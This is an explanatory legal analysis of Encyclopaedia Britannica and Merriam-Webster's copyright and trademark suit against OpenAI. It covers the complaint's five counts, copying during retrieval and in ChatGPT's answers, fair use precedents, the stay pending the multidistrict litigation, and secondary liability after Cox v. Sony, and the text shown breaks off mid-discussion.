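# Britannica v. OpenAI: the claims beyond training, and the remedies sought

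## The lawsuit and its five counts

*Encyclopaedia Britannica v. OpenAI* is a copyright and trademark suit in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster filed it on 13 March 2026 against OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI copied nearly 100,000 of their online articles to train the language models behind ChatGPT. They also allege that OpenAI still copies their pages whenever ChatGPT looks something up to answer a question, and that ChatGPT displays their names beside invented or incomplete text. The complaint has five counts, or separate legal claims, and a court can accept or reject each one individually. No court has ruled on any of them yet. The case has been on hold since 21 April 2026 while the judge deals with older suits against OpenAI.

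### The publishers and their income

Britannica began in Edinburgh in 1768 and gave up its 32-volume print edition in 2012 to publish only in digital form, according to The Next Web (2026). Merriam-Webster publishes the American dictionaries of that name. Both companies depend on people opening their web pages. When someone clicks on a Britannica article in search results, Britannica can show them advertisements and offer a subscription if they want to read in more depth.

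The publishers argue that ChatGPT gives users little reason to click through to their websites because it answers questions in full. Piracy Monitor's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say OpenAI uses their content as clickbait* reprints a passage of the complaint that describes a search engine, by contrast, as an intermediary between people who want information and the publishers who have it. Fortune (2026) quotes the publishers as writing that "ChatGPT starves web publishers, like [the] Plaintiffs, of revenue." They would have to support this allegation with figures, because visits to a website can fall for many reasons, and a reader who asks ChatGPT for a definition might never have gone to Merriam-Webster for it.

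The publishers also say they offered to sell OpenAI a licence. By their account, the two sides first talked in November 2024, after which an OpenAI representative "rebuffed" them, and OpenAI never seriously pursued a deal although it signed licences with similar publishers. Courthouse News quoted these passages from the complaint in *Reference giants launch copyright fight against OpenAI*. OpenAI's version of the talks is not public.

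The episode's importance depends on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that a use which is otherwise fair needs no permission, so turning down a licence is not in itself a wrong. The deals with other publishers probably help Britannica more, because they suggest that a market for such licences exists, and market harm is one factor judges weigh in deciding whether a use is fair.

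### Copyright and trademark

Copyright gives an author control over the copying and adaptation of original expression. It does not cover facts, and for a reference publisher that is a serious limit. Anyone may write that Aaron Burr shot Alexander Hamilton in a duel in July 1804. Britannica owns only its own way of telling it: the sentences, and to some degree an original choice and ordering of the material. (The duel is one of the subjects on which the publishers quote ChatGPT's answers in the complaint.)

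Fair use is the main defence to a copyright claim. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose. OpenAI and other AI companies say that training a model is transformative. The publishers answer that ChatGPT merely repackages what they wrote.

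Trademark law protects the link in people's minds between a name and whoever stands behind the product. The federal statute is the Lanham Act, and the names at issue, called marks, are chiefly "Britannica" and "Merriam-Webster". Suppose ChatGPT told a user that the duel took place in 1805 and credited the date to Britannica. Britannica never wrote that, so nobody has copied anything and copyright doesn't apply. The user may still believe that Britannica vouches for a wrong date, and that is a trademark complaint. If ChatGPT instead reproduced a Britannica article word for word without attaching any name to it, the publishers would have a copyright claim but no trademark claim.

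Lawyers and engineers use the term "hallucination" for false or made-up text that a language model presents as fact. In *Citation frustration part II*, the law firm Reed Smith pointed out that the trademark claim deserves separate attention because it does not require proof that OpenAI copied protected expression, and could succeed even if the training was fair use or licensed.

### Training, retrieval and output

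Understanding the counts also requires knowing when ChatGPT handles a publisher's text. The first point is training, when OpenAI runs very large quantities of text through a model, which adjusts its internal numbers until it is good at predicting which words come next. OpenAI copies the text before any user types a question. The trained model contains a set of numbers rather than a folder of articles, although it can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on.

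Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches for relevant documents and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from that material. This lets it use the current text of a Britannica page, even if the page was edited that morning, instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

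The output is the text the user sees. It may paraphrase or repeat the fetched page, and ChatGPT may show a source's name or a link beside it.

A user's request always produces an output and can trigger retrieval, but it does not train the model again. Piracy Monitor therefore got the timing wrong when it summarised the publishers' case as infringement that happens three times with every user request, in training, in retrieval and in output. The difference between training and retrieval matters because a defence that works for training, such as the argument that a model only learns statistical patterns from a text, fits poorly when a system has fetched a particular article to answer a question.

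### The five counts

The complaint is 44 pages long. The table lists its counts in order, with the statutes named in their headings and, for count five, the subsections Reed Smith identified.

| Count | What the publishers allege | Statute | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copyright infringement, inputs | OpenAI copied their works to train its models and to feed its RAG systems | 17 U.S.C. § 106(1) | Training and retrieval |
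| 2. Copyright infringement, outputs | OpenAI copied their works in ChatGPT's answers to users | 17 U.S.C. § 106(2) | Output |
| 3. Vicarious infringement | OpenAI is responsible for users' infringement because it profits from it and could control it | None in the heading; a doctrine that judges developed | Output, as users obtain it |
| 4. Contributory infringement | OpenAI is responsible for users' infringement because it contributes to it | None in the heading; a doctrine that judges developed | Output, as users obtain it |
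| 5. False designation of origin and dilution | ChatGPT shows the publishers' marks with invented text, and with their text after leaving parts out | 15 U.S.C. § 1125(a) and (c) | Output and its display |

In count one, the publishers combine training and retrieval into a single claim of copying "as inputs". Both involve making a copy, which section 106(1) reserves to the copyright owner, but the fair use factors can come out differently for each. A judge could find that training is transformative but that fetching a live article to write an answer that substitutes for it is not. The federal rules allow summary judgment on part of a claim, so the court does not have to decide count one as a whole.

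The heading of count two cites section 106(2), which gives the owner control over derivative works, such as abridgements and translations. This is a slightly odd fit for the publishers' main allegation about outputs. *Britannica sues OpenAI over AI training* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, describes that allegation as ChatGPT producing "near-verbatim" copies of their entries and definitions. Such copying looks more like reproduction, which section 106(1) covers. The mismatch may matter little, since federal courts do not normally dismiss a claim because the plaintiff cited an imperfect legal theory for it.

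Count five is a trademark claim with two parts. The first, false designation of origin under section 1125(a), applies when people are likely to be misled about who made, sponsored or approved something. The second, dilution under section 1125(c), protects only famous marks and does not require confusion, because the harm is that the name becomes less distinctive or its reputation suffers. The publishers could lose on one and win on the other. Courthouse News counted four copyright claims and one of "trademark dilution", which leaves out false designation of origin. Piracy Monitor introduced all five counts as copyright claims, although the headings it listed show otherwise.

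For all this the publishers want damages, in an amount they have not specified, and a court order to stop the conduct.

### Claims the publishers left out

Other publishers have brought claims against OpenAI that Britannica has not. One is unjust enrichment, a state-law claim that a defendant gained at the plaintiff's expense and should in fairness hand over the gain. Another concerns robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. Some publishers have argued that a crawler that ignores the file violates the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because the Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a work. Britannica also has not brought a claim under the Act's restrictions on removing copyright notices and authors' names from copies.

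In December 2025, three months before Britannica sued, Judge Sidney Stein, who has Britannica's case, dismissed two of these claims in a suit by Ziff Davis, the publisher of technology and gaming sites such as PCMag and IGN. He held that federal copyright law displaced the unjust enrichment claim because Ziff Davis was essentially complaining about the copying of its articles, and Congress has left such claims to the Copyright Act. He also reasoned that robots.txt is a request that the file does not enforce, so a crawler that ignores it has not broken through a barrier, much as a person who walks past a "keep off the lawn" sign has not picked a lock.

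The publishers could still add to the five counts when the suit resumes, because plaintiffs in federal court can amend a complaint early in a case and judges freely grant permission to amend after that. But under the reasoning in Ziff Davis's case, an unjust enrichment claim or a robots.txt claim on similar facts would be unlikely to succeed before the same judge.

### The suits against Perplexity and Anthropic

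OpenAI was the second AI company that Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued. On 10 September 2025, they had sued in the same court Perplexity, a start-up whose "answer engine" responds to searches in prose instead of a list of links. According to *Britannica, Merriam-Webster Sue Perplexity AI Over Scraping* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), their central accusation is that Perplexity uses a bot to crawl and scrape research sites, and takes visits that would otherwise go to the publishers. In both suits, the publishers also complain about invented text presented under their names.

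The two cases share much of their legal theory but differ in procedure. Perplexity is a separate defendant, so its case is not grouped with the OpenAI suits before Judge Stein, and the stay in the OpenAI case does not apply to it. The Perplexity case was still pending in March 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the judge in that case rules first on copying through retrieval, both sides in the OpenAI case will cite the decision, though one trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

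Britannica filed a third suit on 4 December 2026, against Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in federal court in Delaware. Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026) describes a complaint about training, real-time retrieval and answers that copy Britannica's articles. One of the complaint's examples, again about Hamilton and Burr, is a list that Claude allegedly copied in an answer drawn from the web.

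### The stay, and the rulings it waits for

Britannica sued OpenAI after similar cases were well under way. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, had sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen such cases were combined before Judge Stein in a multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which one judge handles the pretrial stages of related suits. By the spring of 2026 the parties in those cases had nearly finished discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial, but Britannica had not yet begun it.

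Judge Stein therefore asked the publishers to explain by 15 April why their case should not wait. They agreed that it should. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits*, a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases, printed the order of 21 April, which both sides had signed up to. (Gracenote, a supplier of data about films, television and music, accepted a stay of its own suit against OpenAI on the same day.) The terms are short:

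- All proceedings and deadlines stop until the court has resolved the summary judgment motions in the other active MDL cases.
- Within 30 days of the rulings the parties must file a joint report proposing a conference and any further steps.
- Either side may ask the judge to lift the stay sooner if it shows good cause.

A motion to dismiss comes earlier in a lawsuit than summary judgment, and a ruling on it means something different. A defendant files the motion near the start, before anything has been proved. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would give the plaintiff a plausible legal claim. OpenAI filed such a motion against the authors in the MDL. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the court could not compare ChatGPT's summaries with the authors' books because the authors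 had attached no examples of infringing answers. Judge Stein let the claim proceed, which established only that it was plausible.

A motion for summary judgment comes after discovery, and each side submits evidence with it. The judge can then decide a claim without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations all moved for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the news organisations counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both figures can be correct, because the first measures copying in the output and the second measures copying of the source articles.

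Britannica's case has reached neither kind of motion. Coverage of the suit mentions no answer from OpenAI, the document in which a defendant admits or denies each allegation and sets out its defences. An answer may not have been due, because a defendant has 21 days to respond after formal service of the complaint, or 60 days if it agrees to do without formal service, and the stay came 39 days after filing. OpenAI has said publicly that its models "are trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use", as Courthouse News reported. That statement addresses training but not the trademark count, and copying a page is not lawful simply because anyone can open it.

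The motions on which the litigation now depends were still undecided on 11 November 2026, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reviewed the dispute. Five days earlier, Judge Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Authors' and publishers' groups supported the plaintiffs, while technology associations, libraries and digital-rights organisations supported OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States government also told the judge that it supports fair use for training, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

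The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief that took neither side but may be the most significant one for Britannica. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, and that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Judge Stein agreed, he would weaken the first half of Britannica's count one and strengthen the second.

Even a clear ruling will not settle Britannica's case outright. *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI's brief against the news publishers, lists five case numbers on its cover, and Britannica's is not among them. As a rule, a court's findings do not bind someone who was not a party. If OpenAI wins, Britannica may therefore still argue that its articles, and ChatGPT's use of them, are different, though it would be arguing this to the judge who had just decided the point. If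 OpenAI loses, Britannica can try to have the result applied against it, since OpenAI was a party and had its chance to contest the issue, but courts have discretion over whether to allow that. The stay also covers count five, even though that count is a trademark claim, to which copyright's fair use defence does not apply.

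## Copying when ChatGPT looks things up and when it answers

A ruling that training is fair use would not resolve the publishers' direct copyright claims over retrieval (part of count one) and ChatGPT's answers (count two). OpenAI's defences to these claims are stronger for some answers than for others.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why Aaron Burr challenged Alexander Hamilton to a duel. If the model answers from what it retained in training, OpenAI fetches nothing, and only the answer can infringe. If ChatGPT searches the web instead, OpenAI's computers handle Britannica's text several times before the user sees the reply.

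In its brief against the news publishers, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI describes the process and calls the feature Browse. The table applies that description to the question about the duel, except for the storage step, which is an allegation from another source.

| Step | What happens | Possible copy | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and receives results from a search engine such as Microsoft's Bing | A short snippet of Britannica's page | § 106(1), reproduction |
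| Fetch | ChatGPT requests the most relevant pages from their websites | The text of the page | § 106(1) |
| Storage (alleged) | OpenAI keeps the text for later questions | A lasting copy of the page | § 106(1) |
| Prompt | ChatGPT picks out a relevant excerpt and gives it to the model with the question | The excerpt | § 106(1) |
| Answer | The model writes a reply, with links to sources | Any wording or arrangement that the reply repeats | § 106(2), derivative works, in the heading of count two; § 106(1) also fits repeated wording |

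The Copyright Act counts something as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that a cable company's buffer did not meet this requirement, because it kept each piece of a programme for 1.2 seconds at most. OpenAI might make the same argument about page text that its computers discard after a reply. The comparison looks weak, because the computers must keep the text for as long as the model takes to write the answer.

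That argument fails if OpenAI keeps the text. *Britannica and Merriam-Webster*, a post about the complaint in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, lists storage among the publishers' allegations. ChatGPT wrote the post, so it is poor evidence of what the complaint says. Only discovery could establish what OpenAI's systems keep.

The retrieval claim may also involve less text than it seems to. OpenAI says that in the news cases, over 96% of the alleged retrieval copies were snippets that came with Bing's search results, and that ChatGPT never requested the pages they were taken from. Britannica has no figures of its own yet.

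### The answers the publishers quote

*The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for 'massive' copyright infringement* (Angelo, 2026) gives two of the publishers' examples with their prompts. One prompt was "How does Merriam-Webster define plagiarize?" ChatGPT allegedly returned a definition identical to the dictionary's. The other was the title of a Britannica article, "10 Things You Need to Know About the Hamilton-Burr Duel", with a subtitle crediting the list to "Hamilton's Burr", apparently the character in the musical. ChatGPT allegedly gave the same quotations as the article, in the same order, and added that Britannica had fact-checked it.

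*Britannica Sues OpenAI, Alleging Copyright Misuse and Brand Harm* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the publishers also say GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, produced near-verbatim text from Britannica's "Education" and "Tourism" articles. According to the ChatGPT-written newsletter post, the prompt asked the model to "write the correct body" of an article with a given title. The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission* includes the publishers' allegation that GPT-4 has "memorized" much of their content. The near-verbatim answers would come from training rather than from a web search, but count two still covers them because it concerns what the user receives.

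How much such examples prove depends partly on whether anyone uses ChatGPT that way. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag, a law professor who supports fair use, argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions". The dictionary question is clearly realistic. Few people would ask a chatbot to write out the body of an encyclopedia article, although the output would still be a copy.

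OpenAI has evidence that this kind of copying is rare for news. Its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no verbatim reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. The expert also used more than 9,400 prompts to try to force copying from 19 articles, and ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for three of the publishers used over 250 million prompts and, by OpenAI's account, got partial reproductions of fewer than 2.6% of the works.

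Those results may not apply to a dictionary. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI reports from the analyses of real conversations were 29 and 43 words, about a sentence or two of a news story but longer than many complete definitions. The date of the conversations also matters, because logs from after OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing books and news would understate any earlier copying. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

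### Wording, selection and facts

Reference works are a hard case for copyright because people consult them mainly for facts. The leading decision is *Feist v. Rural* (1991), in which a publisher copied listings from a telephone company's white pages. The Supreme Court held that names and numbers cannot be copyrighted, however much work went into collecting them, and that alphabetical order is too obvious to protect. Copyright does protect an original selection or arrangement of facts, but the Court called this protection "thin".

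The publishers stress the work of their researchers and fact-checkers, but under *Feist*, effort alone is not enough for copyright protection. They have to point to something original in an entry and show that ChatGPT copied it.

Merriam-Webster defines "plagiarize" in part as "to steal and pass off (the ideas or words of another) as one's own". A lexicographer could word this differently, so copyright probably doesn't exclude the wording as inseparable from the idea. But a single definition is a tiny part of a dictionary, and a teacher would also quote it verbatim to someone who asked for Merriam-Webster's definition. The publishers' claim is much stronger if ChatGPT supplies definitions in bulk to anyone who asks.

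A close paraphrase can still infringe. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the federal appeals court in New York held that most of a company's English "abstracts" of Japanese business news infringed because they followed the articles almost sentence by sentence, with the facts in the same order. OpenAI cites the decision for its rule that anyone may restate facts, but the company that sold the abstracts largely lost. A ChatGPT answer that followed a Britannica article paragraph by paragraph, changing only the adjectives, would be open to the same objection.

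Britannica has no copyright claim over an answer that gives only the facts of the duel (its date, place and outcome), even if ChatGPT got every detail from Britannica's page and the user never visits the site.

Britannica did not write the quotations in its duel article, so its claim rests on how it chose and arranged them. In *Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York held that even a choice of nine baseball statistics could be original enough to protect. Choosing ten quotations from a much larger supply seems at least as likely to qualify. But the protection is thin, so ChatGPT could probably avoid infringing by dropping several quotations and reordering the rest. The allegation that it kept the same quotations in the same order is therefore important.

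### Rulings on AI summaries

Judge Stein has already rejected one version of the argument that a summary infringes copyright. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, claimed that ChatGPT produced unlawful abridgments of its articles. *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v OpenAI and Microsoft* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that he dismissed those claims with prejudice, so the Center cannot bring them again. He explained in his April 2025 opinion that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. The summaries before him were in bullet points and did not track the articles' prose.

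Six months later he let the authors' claims over outputs go ahead. He held that a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's answers substantially similar to the authors' books, citing summaries and an outline for a sequel to George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Particle News' *Judge lets authors download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*. This ruling differs from the April one mostly because a detailed plot summary of Martin's novels takes characters and events he invented, while a summary of the Hamilton–Burr duel repeats historical events.

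In November 2025 another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, considered news summaries in *Advance Local v. Cohere*. A group of publishers had sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over what they called "substitutive summaries" of their articles. Cohere argued that these merely restated facts. Judge McMahon refused to dismiss the claim because the publishers' examples included close paraphrase and phrases taken word for word. (Her ruling also covered trademark claims, which raise separate questions.)

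The three rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. All three apply the same test, whether the answer took protected expression, but to different examples. The April ruling and *Cohere* differ somewhat on how readily a judge should decide that question without a jury. *Cohere* is a more useful precedent for Britannica than the Martin ruling because it involved factual writing. The Center's defeat suggests that Britannica should not rely on ordinary summaries.

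Later rulings have not barred claims over outputs. In the Ziff Davis case that December, Judge Stein accepted that a publisher can plead a workable claim by alleging that AI-generated answers infringe its copyright (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025). In August 2026, he cut or kept out claims in the news suits that included contributory infringement and trademark dilution (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

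The pending summary judgment motion may also leave open whether individual answers infringe. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a claim of substantial similarity between any particular output and an article "would require a separate analysis of copyright infringement". Britannica could therefore lose the argument about training and still ask the court to compare the duel article with ChatGPT's version.

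### Fair use when ChatGPT fetches a page

OpenAI's main defence of retrieval is that it copies pages only to extract facts from them. It relies on cases such as *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The appeals court in California held that this was fair use because copying was the only way to reach the unprotected information in the code. On OpenAI's reasoning, ChatGPT may likewise copy an article if the user receives only facts in new words.

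Under that reasoning, the legality of the fetch depends heavily on what the answer contains. If ChatGPT takes the date of the duel from a Britannica page, *Sega* fits fairly well. If it repeats Britannica's sentences or its list of quotations, OpenAI can no longer say that it copied the page only for the facts.

The publishers reply that ChatGPT "adds no new expression, meaning or message", according to the complaint as quoted by Courthouse News. This is an exaggeration if it describes every answer, since ChatGPT can combine several sources and respond to a question that no single article addresses. Their better argument concerns purpose, because the Supreme Court said in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that a commercial use is less likely to be fair if it shares the original's purpose. OpenAI distinguishes Browse from newspapers by calling it "an interactive research tool".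 But an encyclopedia is also a research tool, so the distinction is weaker against Britannica than against The New York Times.

The US Copyright Office took a position close to the publishers' in a pre-publication report on generative AI in May 2025. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when a system summarises or abridges the works it finds than when it links to them. ChatGPT often does both in the same reply. The report does not bind Judge Stein, and it leaves open how to treat an answer that takes one fact from each of five pages.

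Even some supporters of fair use for training treat what users receive as a separate question. Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation* explained that the government urged the court to assess each use on its own. That argument leaves room for liability where a distinct use substitutes for protected expression. The Wikimedia Foundation's approach goes further and would require chatbots that fetch pages to obey the pages' licences, according to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text with credit and on the same terms. Britannica offers the public no such licence, so under the same rule OpenAI could have to negotiate a price.

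On the second and third fair use factors, OpenAI argues that factual works get less protection and that it uses no more text than it needs. It says that users do not see the excerpts ChatGPT works from, and that the model limits how many words from one source can appear in a reply. The argument about factual works applies to an encyclopedia about as well as to a newspaper. The word limit is less reassuring for a dictionary, because an entire entry may be only a few words long.

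### Lost visits

The publishers predict that losing visits to ChatGPT will start a "downward spiral" (a phrase Angelo quoted from the complaint), in which less revenue leads to less and worse content, which reduces revenue further. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) argues more broadly that a court should count what society loses when AI weakens its sources of information, as well as what society gains from AI.

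In copyright law, though, the cause of the lost visit matters. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the New York appeals court considered Google Books, which had scanned whole books and showed searchers short snippets. The court imagined a student who wants to know what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds the answer in a snippet, and never buys the book. It held that such a lost sale generally does not count, because the student wanted a fact, which the author does not own. OpenAI says this reasoning defeats the lost-traffic argument.

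This is a serious problem for Britannica, since many of its readers presumably come for a date or a name. But Google had turned off snippets for dictionaries, because a single snippet could give a reader everything they wanted from the book. The appeals court mentioned this when it described the limits that made Google's service acceptable. Merriam-Webster can argue that ChatGPT has no such limit and gives the complete definition in the dictionary's own words.

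The publishers can also draw a comparison with *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). Meltwater, a monitoring service, copied news articles and sent excerpts to paying subscribers, who very rarely clicked through to the originals. A Manhattan judge rejected its fair use defence. However, Meltwater delivered the articles' original wording, so the case is much less useful for assessing an answer that ChatGPT has written in its own words.

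OpenAI also denies that the visits have disappeared. Its expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, examined data on individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT did not affect their visits to the news publishers' sites he could study this way. The publishers' experts criticised the analysis but, according to OpenAI, offered no empirical study showing a decline. Britannica will need stronger evidence of a decline than those experts offered.

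Britannica may also have a better chance of finding some. People visit a newspaper for today's events, and OpenAI points out that over 95% of the Times articles in the case predate its own founding in 2015. An encyclopedia article on the duel can answer the same question for decades, which makes it easier for a chatbot to replace. Britannica would still have to separate the visits it lost because ChatGPT copied its expression from those it lost because ChatGPT repeated facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

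### Whether the publishers gave permission

If retrieval is not fair use, OpenAI argues that websites implicitly license automated visits unless they opt out, as they have long done with search engines. OpenAI published the name of its browsing agent and instructions for blocking it through robots.txt, and it says the news publishers knew this and waited. The Times took nearly a year to block the agent. On this theory, OpenAI had permission for whatever it copied before the block.

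The judge in *Meltwater* rejected a similar argument, reasoning that a publisher can let crawlers in without approving every use of what they collect. OpenAI answers that it gave its crawlers separate names for separate uses, so publishers could allow one and refuse another.

The argument would depend, in Britannica's case, on which crawlers its websites blocked and when. Its terms of use prohibit scraping to develop or train AI without written consent, according to amNewYork's *Merriam Webster, Encyclopedia Britannica sue OpenAI for copyright infringement*. OpenAI could reply that looking up a page to answer a question is neither development nor training. The argument would be harder to make for the period after November 2024, when the publishers approached OpenAI about a paid licence, because asking for payment suggests they were not offering their pages for free.

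## Responsibility for what users do

In counts one and two, the publishers allege that OpenAI itself did the copying. OpenAI could reply that the user is the copier, because the user types a request and a machine carries it out. The publishers guard against that reply in counts three and four, where they ask the court to hold OpenAI responsible for infringement by its users. This is called secondary liability, and its two forms are vicarious and contributory infringement. Twelve days after the publishers sued, the Supreme Court made contributory infringement much harder to prove.

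### Who makes the copy

A New York precedent supports OpenAI's possible reply. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, the case about the cable company's buffer, customers could also record programmes on the company's computers and watch them later. The appeals court held that the customer who ordered a recording, not the company, made the copy. The television companies had sued only for direct infringement, so they had no other claim about the recordings.

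AI companies have begun to make similar arguments. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, says its platform only helps users create images at their direction, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Federal rules let a plaintiff plead contradictory claims, and The New York Times did so openly. *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) quotes the newspaper's original complaint, which brought one contributory infringement claim only "to the extent an end-user may be liable as a direct infringer".

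The argument that the user makes the copy is stronger when the user has chosen the text, much as the cable customer chose a programme. Someone who asks for Merriam-Webster's definition of "plagiarize" has done so, but someone who asks why Burr challenged Hamilton has not, and may not know that the answer follows a Britannica article. Copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge, so if this user made the copy, asking a history question could make them an infringer. A court would have good reason to treat OpenAI as the copier instead.

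Both secondary counts also require that a user infringed. If a teacher's copy of a definition is fair use, OpenAI cannot be secondarily liable for it. But a user may well infringe by posting a copied Britannica article on a public website, whoever made the first copy.

### Vicarious infringement

A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. The New York appeals court applied this test in *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963) to a department store chain that took a percentage of the sales at record counters run by another business. That business sold bootleg records, and the court held the chain liable even though the chain didn't know about the infringement, according to *Chapter 10* of a CALI copyright casebook.

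The publishers can probably show that OpenAI is able to supervise its users. OpenAI can close their accounts, says it trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies of old news articles, and has added a filter against reproducing protected text. These safeguards help OpenAI show that it does not want users to infringe, but they are also evidence that it can control what users receive.

The financial interest will be harder to prove. When Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox over piracy by its subscribers, a federal appeals court in Virginia rejected the vicarious claim. Subscribers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music, so Cox did not profit directly from the piracy. ChatGPT's users likewise pay the same subscription, or nothing, whether or not an answer contains a copied article.

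Courts have also found a direct financial interest where infringing material draws customers to a service. The publishers would need evidence that people use ChatGPT partly to get copied text. Showing that people like ChatGPT because it gets dates right would not be enough, since copyright does not protect dates. OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces news articles verbatim suggests that few people use it to get copied text, although dictionary users may behave differently. Selling an advertisement beside a copied entry would connect OpenAI's income more closely to the copying.

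Judge Stein's main ruling on secondary liability gives little guidance on this claim. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), he listed vicarious infringement among The Times's claims, but the defendants had not asked him to dismiss it. The claims also differ, because The Times accused Microsoft of controlling and profiting from infringement by OpenAI, while Britannica's count three is about OpenAI's control over the public.

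### Contributory infringement when Britannica sued

On 13 March 2026, the governing test in New York came from *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971). It imposed liability on anyone who, knowing of the infringing activity, "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it (quoted in Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Material contribution was the easiest of the three to allege against an AI company, because it did not require proof that the company wanted anyone to infringe.

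Judge Stein applied the test in April 2025, when he refused to dismiss the contributory claims of The Times, the Daily News newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting. He first found it plausible that users had infringed. He based this on more than 100 pages of allegedly infringing answers attached to The Times's complaint, dozens of examples from the Daily News papers, and allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to the passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

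He also held that, at this stage, the plaintiffs only had to allege facts suggesting that OpenAI and Microsoft knew, or had reason to know, that users were infringing. They did not have to show that the companies knew of specific infringements.

The defendants argued that ChatGPT has substantial lawful uses, a defence that had protected the makers of video recorders. Judge Stein thought it was too early to decide this. McCarthy (2025) explains in *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling* that Stein also saw OpenAI and Microsoft as having a continuing relationship with their users, unlike a company that sells a machine and has no further contact with the buyer. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the review, concluded that OpenAI could not escape liability by blaming its users, since it might still be liable for contributing to their infringement.

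In December 2025 Judge Stein let Ziff Davis's contributory claim proceed for the same reasons. In the same opinion he addressed OpenAI's objection that Ziff Davis's own lawyers and experts had prompted the answers it complained of, an objection Britannica is likely to face too. He reasoned that if ChatGPT gave such answers to Ziff Davis, it was plausible that it gave them to others. He was discussing a separate claim, about copies stripped of copyright information, but the inference applies equally to infringement by users. At trial the publishers would need evidence that users received such copies.

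### What *Cox v. Sony* requires

The Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Over about two years, a firm working for the music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to infringe. Sony pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

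All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in just two ways:

- Inducement, which means that the provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts". The Court's example was *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which two companies had marketed their file-sharing software as a tool for infringement.
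- A service tailored to infringement, which means one that is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful uses. Sony's own Betamax video recorder had passed this test in 1984, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

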